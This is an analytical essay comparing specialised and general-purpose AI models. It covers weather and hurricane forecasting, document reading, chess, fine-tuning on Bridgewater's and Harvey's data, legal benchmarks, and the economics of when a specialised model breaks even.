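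NHC forecasters see the model's output, so the official forecasts aren't independent of it either. The forecasters began using AI models in late June 2025 and added Google's to some of their combined forecasts in 2026, according to Dan Brown of the NHC in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Brown said that a single model's forecasts can change wildly between runs, so specialists have to decide which models to trust for a given storm. They also use live data from aircraft and satellites. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models first predicted that it would head towards Louisiana. Google's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

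It is hard to say how specialised the model is. Ferran Alet, who leads Google DeepMind's work on cyclones, told the news agency AFP that the company has no hurricane-specific model, only its everyday weather model pushed to its limits. But the company has released a version called WeatherNext Cyclones, trained partly on storm records that an ordinary weather model wouldn't need. The model is highly specialised compared with a chatbot, but a generalist compared with the local hurricane models that it beat on most measures. Learning about weather everywhere seems to have helped it. It works with data about 100 times coarser than the local models use, and Google DeepMind doesn't fully understand why that is enough.

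### Scanned documents

Companies convert huge numbers of scanned pages, often with tables and formulas, into text. Rosenblat mentions Docling, a family of models whose smallest has 258 million parameters, as a way to avoid feeding 100-page files to an expensive general model, but gives no accuracy figures.

In January 2026 the Chinese company Baidu published such figures for PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a document reader with 0.9 billion parameters. The figures come from OmniDocBench, a public test of 1,355 pages, including research papers, newspapers and handwritten notes. The overall score is the average of three scores, each out of 100.

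| Model | Text | Formulas | Tables | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 96.5 | 94.2 | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.3 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93.1 | 88.1 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 82.7 | 85.5 |

Qwen3-VL-235B has about 260 times as many parameters as Baidu's model. Baidu's system first divides a page into blocks, such as paragraphs and tables, and works out their order. It then reads each block separately, so it never has to read the whole page at once. The model that reads the blocks was built on a small general language model.

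The lead may be smaller on a company's own scans, because Baidu tested its own product and developers can tune a model to a public test. General models are also improving. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.0, and the next version scored 2.3 points higher. Baidu's model also improved on its predecessor's 92.6, so the gap between the two companies shrank only from 4.5 to 4.2 points. General models released since January may have reduced it further.

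A difference of a few points can matter when the volume is large. The text scores imply that roughly 3.5% of characters need correcting with Baidu's model and 6.5% with Gemini 3 Pro. But a general model can also answer questions about the page and may notice that an invoice's total is wrong.

### What these tasks have in common

Most of these tasks involve kinds of data that are rare in general models' training. Weather data are grids of temperatures, winds and pressures, and a protein's structure is a set of positions in space. Specialised models have their smallest lead on scanned pages, possibly because these are images, which frontier models already handle well.

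The tasks on which specialised models still lead have a clear measure of success. A chess program can play itself millions of times, because the rules are exact and every game has a result. Weather forecasters can check a predicted storm track within days. But a clear measure isn't enough to keep a specialised model ahead. Programming contests have one too, and OpenAI's general model o3 still overtook the specialised o1-ioi.

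Speed probably explains more of the difference between chess and programming. A programming problem may need a few hundred attempts, which a language model can write. A chess engine examines millions of positions a second, far too many for a language model to write out one at a time. Search can help language models too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a language model that reached grandmaster level when combined with search, using an amount of search closer to that of human players.

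Weather forecasts have to meet a deadline. The National Hurricane Center publishes each forecast three hours after the observations it starts from, and the main American physics model finishes about an hour too late. Forecasters have to use its previous run, adjusted to match the storm's latest position. AI models run much faster, which is also why Google can produce 1,000 versions of a forecast.

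Building knowledge of the problem into a model helps in several of these cases, as with AlphaFold's grid of pairs and Stockfish's quick updates. This advantage seems the least likely to last, since AlphaFold 3 did well after its developers removed some of that knowledge.

Rosenblat also lists text tasks on which specialised models have succeeded. A 4-billion-parameter model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some information-search tests, and another model beat the GPT-5 series at a few kinds of negotiation. These results are weaker evidence of a lasting lead, because the general models date from 2025 and their developers have since released better ones.

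### General agents that use or build specialised systems

A general-purpose agent can run Stockfish and report its move instead of working out a move itself. Users would then get superhuman chess from a general assistant and might not know that it used a specialised program. The same agent could use AlphaFold to predict a protein's structure or send a scanned page to a document reader.

This weakens the claim that people will choose specialised products over general ones, but not the claim that specialised systems give better answers. Switching to another assistant would not change the chess moves, but losing access to Stockfish would reduce the assistant's play to its own level, about 2,200 for the best general model in Bhaskar and colleagues' test. The general model still contributes by understanding the request, choosing the tool and explaining the result. QUEEN's low scores for explaining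 chess ideas suggest this contribution is valuable.

An AI agent can also build a specialised system itself. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) examined chess engines that AI coding agents had written in many programming languages. The strongest, written in Java, was rated about 2,096. That is far below Stockfish and close to GPT-5.6 Sol's rating when it plays directly, though the scales may differ. An agent that needs the best move would therefore do better to download an existing engine than to write one.

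A general model did much better with hurricanes. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to correct the storm strengths predicted by AIFS, a free AI weather model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. AIFS predicts storms' paths well but badly underestimates strong winds because its grid is too coarse to show a storm's centre. One scientist described the goal, the available data and the scoring method. Claude downloaded the storm records, chose 112 measurements as inputs, and trained and tested the models in a few hours. The scientist then checked the work and told Claude to simplify its overcomplicated first design.

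The finished system, AIFS-TC, averages the predictions of two kinds of small machine-learning model and adds the result to AIFS's forecast. It was trained on storms from 2016 to 2024. The table gives its average error in maximum wind speed, in knots, for storms from 2025.

| Storms | AIFS alone | AIFS-TC | Google's model | Official forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 28.9 | 10.8 | 10.2 | not available |
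| North Atlantic and eastern Pacific | 35.3 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Rapidly strengthening storms in those two regions | 71.1 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 20.1 |

The differences between the last three columns could all be due to chance. The test covered only 70 storms worldwide, so it could have missed a modest real difference. It also slightly disadvantages the official forecasts, because forecasters have to issue them before the two AI systems finish running.

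Claude built a specialised forecaster, AIFS-TC, which now runs without Claude. If general models can do this in many fields, specialist teams will have less of an advantage, but there may be more specialised models, since each one will take less work to make. However, AIFS-TC is a favourable example, because the problem suited standard methods, other researchers had already published similar corrections, and Claude could start from a weather model that the European Centre had trained.

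## Can a model trained on an organisation's own data stay ahead?

A model trained on an organisation's own data can beat the frontier models available at the time. The best evidence is a study from June 2026, in which a fine-tuned model sorted an investment firm's documents more accurately than any frontier model tested, and much more cheaply. Nobody has yet shown that such a lead lasts. In law, newer general models have repeatedly caught up with specialised ones, but the developers of those specialised models mostly didn't use private data.

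### Judgement that nobody has published

Frontier developers can pay experts to write examples, but they don't have the decisions an investment firm's staff made last week about which articles were worth reading. Some of what guides those decisions isn't written down even inside the firm, because experts can often recognise a good answer without being able to state a rule for it. Fine-tuning can use the decisions themselves, whereas a prompt contains only what someone has put into words.

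Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026) argue that tuning a model for one firm may give a longer-lasting lead than tuning it for a whole profession. Their Financial Times article was published in Arabic by the newspaper Al Bayan as *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟*. They accept that earlier specialised models usually matched only the previous generation of frontier models, but they say outside developers cannot get a firm's private judgements, however much public data they collect. They compare a frontier model to a capable trainee, and a firm's own model to an employee who has spent years learning how the firm works.

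This argument works only if the firm's judgement differs from that of most informed investors. If they would pick the same articles, a better general model could learn to pick them too. The argument also fails if the general model can get the information another way, such as from examples of the firm's past decisions supplied with each question.

### Sorting documents at Bridgewater

The June study came from Bridgewater, a large hedge fund, which trained its model using a service sold by the AI company Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes six tasks from investors' daily work.

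Three of the tasks are about relevance. The model decides whether a news article matters to a senior investment professional, whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are going, and whether a research document helps answer an investor's question. The other three are about boilerplate, the standard text that recurs across documents. The model finds where the boilerplate begins in a document or an email, or finds the last page of fresh analysis in a research report that may not contain any.

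Investors find these tasks easy but struggle to explain their decisions. For example, two *Financial Times* articles were both about geopolitics, but the one about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland was irrelevant, while the one about US shares falling after he threatened new tariffs on China was relevant.

Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% accuracy when the prompt simply stated each task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote detailed instructions and changed how some questions were put. For example, the models did better when they could choose between "relevant and interesting", "relevant but uninteresting" and "irrelevant". The middle option suits news such as a small company's stock market launch, which is financially relevant but too minor to interest a firm that follows whole economies. Better prompts raised accuracy to the mid-70s, and automatic methods for improving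 prompts did not raise it further. The best frontier model reached 78.2%, just under the 80% that the investors wanted before they would trust a system in their daily work.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its score rose from 44.8% to 84.7%, and it made 29.8% fewer mistakes than the best frontier model. It also cut the inference cost per task by a factor of 13.8. That saving comes from using a smaller model, which would have been useless for the job without the training. Thinking Machines gives no dollar amounts, and the ratio excludes the cost of training and of the experts' time.

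### Finding the wrong labels

Bridgewater first bought labelled examples from outside companies whose staff weren't investment experts. Models trained on these examples did badly, and when the researchers read the models' reasoning they realised that many of the labels were wrong.

Having experts relabel every example was too expensive, so the researchers trained a model on the bought labels and then used it to label the same examples again. If the model's label differed from the bought one, either the example was difficult or the bought label was wrong, so they sent the example to an expert. They used this procedure only to clean the training data and tested the final model on separate documents.

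The method saves a lot of work, but it can miss mistakes that the outside labellers made consistently. A model can learn such a mistake, and its output then matches the wrong label, so no expert sees the example.

### What each training step added

The basic training was a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times and answers that score above the group's average become more likely. This alone raised accuracy to 73.5%, and the researchers then made three changes:

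- They trained on one batch of examples from each task in turn, instead of mixing the tasks within every batch.
- They changed the rule for updating the model's parameters. The answers come from a slightly older copy of the model, so training weights each token by how much its probability has changed since then. The new rule caps those weights, with different limits for increases and decreases.
- They added a teacher, an earlier copy of the model itself, and penalised the student for drifting away from it.

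The penalty works as follows:

adjusted score = score − β × average of (ln p_student − ln p_teacher)

Here p is the probability that each model gives to a token in the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β were 0.1 and the student gave every token twice the teacher's probability, a correct answer worth 1 would count as 0.93. Every 20 steps, the current model replaced the teacher if its accuracy on a separate set of examples was the highest so far.

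The table shows how the model performed with each part of the method removed. F1, used to score the three relevance tasks, combines the share of relevant documents the model finds with the share of its choices that are right.

| Version of Qwen3-235B | Accuracy, all six tasks | F1, relevance tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.8% | 55.2% |
| Basic reinforcement learning | 73.5% | 89.0% |
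| Full method | 84.7% | 93.0% |
| Full method without taking tasks in turn | 72.2% | 89.0% |
| Full method without the new update rule | 74.6% | 90.6% |
| Full method without a teacher | 72.4% | 87.9% |
| Full method with a teacher that never changes | 81.6% | 89.4% |

Removing any one of the three changes lowered the model's score by 10 to 12 points, roughly back to its level after basic training. Those drops add up to far more than the total improvement, so the changes evidently depend on each other. A firm that copied only part of the method might see no improvement.

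The later steps may also have had little to do with investment judgement. Between basic training and the full method, F1 on the relevance tasks rose by 4 points, while accuracy across all six tasks rose by 11. If accuracy on the relevance tasks also rose by about 4 points, accuracy on the boilerplate tasks must have risen by about 18. Finding where the standard text begins takes familiarity with a firm's documents, but it isn't the kind of expertise that makes a firm better at investing. The study doesn't report accuracy for each task, so this can't be confirmed.

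*Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Bridgewater's own version of the article, concludes that the model learned from proprietary labels, not merely from public financial text. Neither version reports results for a model trained only on public financial text, so the study doesn't test that claim directly. Both also omit the number of test documents, so it is hard to judge how much of the 6.5-point lead could be due to chance.

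### Harvey's early lead in law

Harvey, a legal software company, has been trying to beat general models for longer than Bridgewater. OpenAI's *Harvey* describes a model for researching case law that OpenAI built with the company. Harvey had already tried ordinary fine-tuning and retrieval, but neither was good enough for lawyers looking for cases to support an argument. The two companies then added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data, first cases from Delaware and later cases from the whole United States. Lawyers from ten large firms preferred the custom model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time, usually because they were longer and more complete. LawSites' *Harvey AI to Move Out of Early Access Phase* (2024) reported that Harvey planned to add other jurisdictions.

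Court decisions are public, so other developers could train on them too. In 2024 Harvey also reported that its proprietary models beat leading general models on BigLaw Bench, its own test of legal work. Less than a year later, in May 2025, Harvey (2025) announced that seven general models did better than its original system when run inside its software. The company added models from Anthropic and Google to the OpenAI models it already used. General models also improved without Harvey's software, from about 60% on BigLaw Bench in 2024 to about 90% in early 2026, according to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026).

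In March 2026, *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design* (Grupen, 2026) still defended using several companies' models, partly because this made Harvey less dependent on any one company. But by then open-weight models had become good enough to offer another way to reduce that dependence, and within months Harvey was fine-tuning them.

### The Legal Agent Benchmark

BigLaw Bench had become so easy that it no longer separated the best models. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, May 2026) introduced a harder test with 1,250 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Each task gives a model a folder of documents and a short instruction, like one a partner might give a junior lawyer. The model has to produce a finished piece of work.

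One task concerns the fictional purchase of a software company for $458 million. The model gets a folder containing eight important contracts mixed with other documents. It has to find contract terms that take effect when the company changes owner, assess the risk to the deal and write a memo for the board. An AI grader checks the memo against 57 criteria, which cover nine legal issues planted in the documents.

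A model passes a task only if it meets every criterion, because a memo that misses one serious risk could ruin a deal. If a model had a 96% chance of meeting each of 57 criteria, independently of the others, it would pass the task about 10% of the time. At 98%, it would pass about 32% of the time. Real mistakes tend to cluster in the harder tasks, so models pass more often than this calculation suggests, but a small improvement in average quality can still greatly increase the number of tasks passed.

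Fireworks AI, a company that runs and fine-tunes open-weight models, worked with Harvey on a sample of 100 tasks. It ran Kimi K2.6 on the benchmark's tasks, kept the attempts that met the criteria and fine-tuned the model on them.

| Model | Tasks passed | Average share of criteria met | Inference cost for 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 91.1% | $954 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 89.2% | $560 |
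| GLM 5.1 | 12 | 89.2% | $121 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 86.3% | $75 |
| Kimi K2.6, fine-tuned | 15 | 87.6% | $84 |

The fine-tuned model passed one task more than Claude Opus 4.7 at less than a tenth of the cost. But most of the saving came from choosing Kimi, which already passed as many tasks as GPT-5.5 before any fine-tuning. Training added four tasks out of 100, which could easily be luck, and Claude still met more of the criteria on average. (Fireworks and Harvey got an even higher score, 18, by letting GLM 5.1 consult Claude.)

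The scores also depend heavily on how the test is run. Blockchain.News' *Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark Results* (2026) reports that in Harvey's own first results, Claude Opus 4.7 had a pass rate of 7.1% and GPT-5.5 had 2.1%. Those differences are larger than the gain from fine-tuning Kimi.

The tie with the frontier didn't last long. According to Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor, Anthropic had released a new Claude Opus a few days before Fireworks published its results, and that model took back the lead, although the cost saving remained.

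### Tenet

In August 2026 Harvey announced Tenet, a fine-tuned version of Kimi K3, as a research preview. Harvey trained it by reinforcement learning on about 1,750 tasks in the same format as the benchmark's. The reward combined the share of criteria met with the number of legal issues solved, plus a bonus for a perfect answer. Among equally good attempts, training favoured those that used fewer tokens. The work took two months and used about 150 Nvidia B300 GPUs.

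According to Fireworks AI, Tenet passed 19.7% of the tasks that Harvey had held back for testing, compared with 10.8% for Kimi K3. Tenet cost $5.92 per task, only slightly more than Kimi K3's $5.62. On a related test of contract work, Tenet passed 11.3% and Kimi K3 passed 9.3%, but that test had only 50 tasks, so the difference is one task.

Tenet also improved on tests that weren't part of its training. It scored 74.0% on the corporate law section of APEX Agents, a test from the data company Mercor, compared with Kimi K3's published score of 58.8%. However, Harvey ran Tenet with its own harness, and found that this harness alone raised Kimi K3's score to 67.5%. Training therefore accounts for 6.5 points of the 15.2-point gain.

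A separate experiment better isolates the effect of training. Harvey tested models on reviewing the documents for a company takeover, where a single task can involve 80 million tokens. No standard system met more than 43.8% of the criteria. GLM-5.2 reached 46.1% with a harness designed for searching huge collections, and 60.1% after training in that harness.

Harvey used no customer data to train Tenet, so the model isn't an example of training on an organisation's private data. The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* reports that Harvey used public legal material, synthetic cases and work by lawyers, some of whom it hired through the data companies Mercor and Snorkel. Frontier developers are also Mercor's customers and could commission similar material, so Tenet's lead over general models is less well protected than Bridgewater's.

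### Newer models on the same benchmark

General models have improved on the legal benchmark since August. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) tested 44 models on 120 private tasks, and the table shows some of its results from 19 November.

| Model | Tasks passed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | $10.55 |
| Muse Ember | 25.0% | $0.12 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | $12.87 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | $7.33 |
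| Kimi K3 | 12.9% | $4.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | $19.37 |

Vals AI didn't list Tenet, and its new scores aren't comparable with those from the older version of the test that Harvey used, because Harvey has since removed 17 criteria that no model could meet and Vals AI has improved the software. With these changes, Kimi K3's score rose by about 2 points, or a fifth. If Tenet's score rose similarly, it would pass 22% to 24% of the tasks, behind Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Ember but ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra and far ahead of Claude Fable 5.2. With only 120 tasks, gaps of a few points could be due to chance. Muse Ember's price is a bigger problem for Tenet, because when a general model costs 12 cents a task, there is much less reason to pay for a cheaper specialised one.

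The order is different under the grading in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, which gives no credit for work that contains a seriously misleading false statement. GPT-6.2 Astra was the best general model, with 15.0%, but Astra for Law, OpenAI's version for lawyers, scored 20.8%. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) describes this version as a "configuration", and the product includes a legal search index, so its lead may come from retrieval and instructions rather than fine-tuning. Either way, a company that specialises in law now has to compete with a frontier developer's own legal product.

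### Could retrieval supply the private data instead?

An organisation can use retrieval to give its documents to a frontier model instead of training its own. In the comparison of Gemma and MedGemma, medical training added little once both models had the right abstracts.

Harvey has tested training on a firm's records, using about 100 million tokens of synthetic client files. The task was to find useful earlier work. An ordinary model searched the files again for every question. Harvey and the company Engram instead trained a 27-billion-parameter model to study the files in advance, write a million tokens of notes and absorb some of the content into its parameters. Harvey reports that this model then used 58% fewer tokens and did about as well as leading frontier models at a tenth of the cost per question.

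So training on the firm's records made the small model cheaper to use without putting it ahead on quality. It is also unclear how much the training contributed, because the model could consult its notes. A firm could give the same notes to a frontier model, but Harvey doesn't report trying that.

Retrieval gives an organisation more control over facts than training does. A law firm can delete a document or limit who can open it, but it can't easily remove what a model has learned from that document. This matters when one client's files must stay hidden from lawyers who work for another client.

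Retrieval is less obviously suited to judgement, which may not be explained in any document. But for each new article, Bridgewater could retrieve a few dozen similar ones and show a frontier model how its experts had labelled them. The study doesn't mention such a test. If this approach worked, the private labels would still be valuable, but Bridgewater wouldn't need its own model to benefit from them.

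### Training again on each new model

The best reason to expect a lasting lead is that a firm can reuse its labels to train a better open-weight model when one appears. Bridgewater's results suggest that switching to a newer model could help, because Qwen3-235B was already more than a year old when the study came out. Frontier models would then have to improve faster than open-weight models to close the gap.

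Bridgewater's researchers also found that GPT-5.4 was only slightly more accurate on their tasks than GPT-5.2, despite costing 43% more. This is weak evidence about future models, since OpenAI released the two versions only a few months apart. GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after the study, and testing them with the same prompts would show much more about how long the lead lasts.

Harvey has already changed base models, using Kimi K2.6 for an experiment and then Kimi K3 for Tenet. Each change takes work, and a newer base isn't always better. On Vals AI's test, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 11.7% of the tasks, slightly fewer than Kimi K3, and cost more than twice as much to run.

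Labels also go out of date as a firm's interests change, so its experts have to keep supplying new ones. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor ask whether employees will want to help train a model on skills they spent decades acquiring, when their employer might then dismiss them.

Most of the companies reporting these successes have a commercial interest in them. Thinking Machines and Fireworks sell fine-tuning, and Harvey sells legal software. Bridgewater, which says its model is accurate enough for its daily work, is more persuasive because it is a customer. An independent test on another firm's private data would be even more convincing.

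### Relying on Chinese models

The 2026 models from Bridgewater and Harvey described here all started from Chinese open-weight models. Bridgewater used Qwen, and Harvey used Kimi, GLM and Qwen. Some American open-weight models are much weaker at this kind of work. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL passed 3.8% of the tasks on Vals AI's test, compared with 12.9% for Kimi K3.

Harvey's choice is striking because OpenAI is one of its investors. The Next Web also reports that companies that offer Kimi K3 as a service and earn more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and that Harvey's revenue is running at more than $350 million a year. Under the European Union's AI Act, most of the duties for a lightly modified model stay with the original developer, so a European law firm that used Tenet would depend partly on documentation from Moonshot.

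A firm that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer stops publishing new ones. But it would lose the next base model to train on, and with it the main reason to expect its lead to last. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor note that closed American models carry political risks too, since the US government briefly restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos. A firm that owns its labels and test questions can still use them to train and test another base model, though that model may be weaker.

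## When is a specialised model the cheaper choice?

A specialised model is the cheaper choice if its owner can recover the cost of making it before a general-purpose model does the same job for a similar price. At the prices in Harvey's first legal experiment, recovering an assumed fixed cost of $500,000 takes about 57,000 tasks. General models are getting cheaper so quickly that the owner may have only about a year to complete those tasks.

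### Adding up the costs

The simplest comparison uses the fixed cost F and two inference costs per task, c_g for the general model and c_s for the specialised one. Each task saves c_g − c_s, so the specialised model pays for itself after this many tasks:

break-even volume = F / (c_g − c_s)

On the legal benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 cost $9.54 a task and the fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 cost $0.84, and they passed about the same number of tasks. With F at $500,000:

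500,000 / (9.54 − 0.84) ≈ 57,000 tasks

A firm of 1,000 lawyers who each gave the model one task per working day would break even in about three months. A firm of 50 would need five years, although a software company such as Harvey can spread the cost over many small firms.

The real fixed cost could be much lower or higher than $500,000. Jha retrained a cut-down model in under three hours on one machine. Harvey used about 150 Nvidia B300 GPUs over two months for Tenet. If they all ran the whole time at an assumed $5 an hour each, the chips alone cost about $1.1 million. Data can cost as much as computing. If a $200-an-hour expert spends 15 minutes on each of 5,000 examples, the labels cost $250,000.

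The owner also has to keep testing the model and replacing outdated labels. Suppose this upkeep costs $200,000 a year and the model lasts two years. The owner must then recover $450,000 a year, which takes about 52,000 tasks a year, compared with 29,000 without upkeep. General models need some upkeep too. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Anthropic warns investors about changing usage limits and the retirement of older models, either of which can force a customer to rework and retest its software.

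Mistakes can matter more than any of these costs. The fine-tuned Kimi met 87.6% of the legal benchmark's criteria and Claude met 91.1%. On a task with 57 criteria, Kimi would miss about two more than Claude. Its $8.70 saving disappears if each extra miss costs more than $4.36 to find and fix, which is less than a minute of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. Some of the missed points may be too minor to need fixing, but the inference bill is a small part of the cost of legal work.

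### The general model to compare against

Claude was an expensive alternative, but the original Kimi K2.6 cost $0.75 a task, 9 cents less than the fine-tuned version. A buyer who could have used the original can therefore recover the cost of fine-tuning only through better work, not cheaper inference. The fine-tuned model passed four more tasks out of 100. If each extra pass saves $100 of a lawyer's time, fine-tuning saves $3.91 a task after the extra 9 cents and breaks even after about 128,000 tasks, assuming the four extra passes weren't luck.

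The right value for c_g is the price of the cheapest general model that meets the buyer's standard, and that price can change suddenly. Muse Ember cost 12 cents a task on the newer version of the legal benchmark. If c_g were near that price, a specialised model that costs 84 cents would lose money on every task.

Even smaller cuts to the general model's price can greatly raise the volume at which a specialised model breaks even. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors Claude Opus 5.5 had reduced customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A cut of that size to the general model's cost of $9.54 per task would raise the break-even volume from 57,000 tasks to about 102,000. If the general model's price fell tenfold and the specialised model's stayed the same, the specialised model would save 11 cents a task and break even at about 4.4 million tasks.

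### How fast are general models getting cheaper?

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. They found that the price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, an OpenAI o3 model released in January 2025 could score 75% on a hard multiple-choice science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

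The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. It falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. General models are therefore more likely to undercut a specialised model that matches today's frontier than one whose job they could already do two years ago.

Other estimates of how fast costs fall vary widely. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics. The April 2025 model used 43 million tokens. The December model used only 5 million and cost roughly a third as much, despite its higher price per token. The article estimates that costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold a year. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, which uses measured costs per task, puts the rate at about 30-fold.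 *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but 3.2-fold on another.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower decline. Zhu collected about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality. Prices roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026 (a fall of 0.73 log points a year). The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' greater token use outweighed the lower price per token.

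These results probably differ because Roodman and Bye's buyer always switches to the cheapest model that reaches a certain score, whereas Zhu's index follows prices across the market. A company with a narrow, repetitive task and a good test of its own can switch as Roodman and Bye's buyer does, and such a company is also the most likely to consider a specialised model.

Benchmarks may exaggerate the fall in prices, since a cheap new model can do well on a public test if its training data included similar questions. When Zhu excluded benchmarks suspected of this, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated price trend moved by 0.49 log points a year, an amount equal to two-thirds of its original size. Nils Lehr argued in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that prices are low partly because investors cover AI companies' losses. That may be true of some companies, but Anthropic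 reported an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter of 2026.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halve every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, but show almost no trend for flagship models. Buyers of flagship models get more capability instead of lower prices. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on its index of many benchmarks has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A specialised model therefore competes with cheap general models on price and with flagship models on quality.

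### The rule for chips, applied to models

Thompson and Spanuth's rule gives the lead a specialised chip needs at the start to be worth buying when general chips keep improving. They didn't apply it to AI models, so the numbers below are an extension of their work and not one of their findings. Here T is the number of years a specialised model needs to repay its cost, and λ is the yearly improvement in general models' performance per dollar:

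required lead = ((1 + λ)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + λ))

If performance per dollar rises tenfold a year, λ is 9. A specialised model that takes one year to repay its cost must start with about 3.9 times the general model's performance per dollar (9 / 2.303). One that takes two years must start with about 21.5 times (99 / 4.605).

| General models' performance per dollar | Lead needed if T is one year | Lead needed if T is two years |
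|---|---|---|
| Rises 48% a year, like CPUs in 2000–2004 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Doubles each year (roughly Zhu's estimate) | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Rises 5-fold a year | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Rises 10-fold a year | 3.9 | 21.5 |
| Rises 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye's estimate) | 4.7 | 32.7 |

Even when CPUs were improving fastest, a specialised product with a two-year payback had to be only 50% better than a CPU at the start. At the rates of improvement measured for AI models, a specialised model with the same payback period may need to start 20 or 30 times better than a general-purpose one.

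The rule undervalues specialised models in one respect, because it counts the huge amount of work that general models could do in the final months. A law firm with a fixed number of contracts to review has no use for the extra work. It wants the contracts reviewed for the least money, so the required lead at tenfold improvement is about 2.6 for one year and 4.7 for two.

The legal example shows what this means in practice. If the price of Claude's level of work falls tenfold a year from $9.54, it reaches $0.84 after about 1.06 years. All the savings have to come before then. For each task that the firm runs per year, the total saving is the area between the two price curves:

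(9.54 − 0.84) / ln(10) − 0.84 × 1.06 ≈ $2.89

The firm therefore needs about 173,000 tasks a year to recover $500,000. If the price only halves each year, as Zhu's index suggests, the firm has about three and a half years to recover the money and needs about 52,000 tasks a year.

### Why models are easier to keep up to date

Unlike a chip, whose speed is fixed, a finished model can become cheaper to run by moving to newer chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, almost exactly the rate for CPUs in the early 2000s. If a specialised model's running cost falls in line with that, the lead it needs at tenfold yearly improvement drops from 3.9 to 3.2 for one year of use, and from 21.5 to about 14 for two years.

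Retraining helps much more. An owner who fine-tunes a new open-weight model every six months needs a lead of only 1.9, because each model has to stay ahead for only six months. The second round should also cost less, because the owner already has the labels and test questions. If those made up $400,000 of the original $500,000, repeating the rest would cost $100,000 and take about 11,500 tasks to recover at the original prices.

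This depends on open-weight models improving about as fast as closed ones. They seem to in computer security, where Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. The large numbers in the table therefore mostly show the risk of training a model once and relying on it for years, which few owners have to do.

### The case for small models

An AI agent calls a language model many times to complete a job, often for something simple such as choosing a tool or filling in a form. Most agents send all these calls to a single large general model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* argues that this is wasteful and outlines a way to move the calls to small models. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, also recommends small models as the default, with large ones kept for harder work such as judgements that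 affect safety. It argues that waiting for tools and passing data around often hold agents up, so a model with more knowledge wouldn't help much.

Agents make many calls, but a small model saves little on each one. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent jobs a day with 50 calls each, and a fine-tuned small model cuts the price of a call from 1 cent to 0.1 cents. The company saves $450 a day, so it would recover a development cost of $500,000 in about three years, or $10,000 in 22 days. Fine-tuning small models for agents therefore makes sense when each model is cheap to produce, which is plausible if the agent's own records supply the training examples.

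A small model can also lose its cost advantage if its chips are often idle. The paper's estimate that a small model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve assumes that both models run efficiently. If a company rents a chip for its own small model and uses it 5% of the time, while a large provider keeps its chips busy 60% of the time, the company pays 12 times as much for each second of useful work, which could cancel the whole saving. A service that runs fine-tuned models for many customers can avoid much of this waste by keeping one base model loaded and adding a small set of extra weights for each customer.

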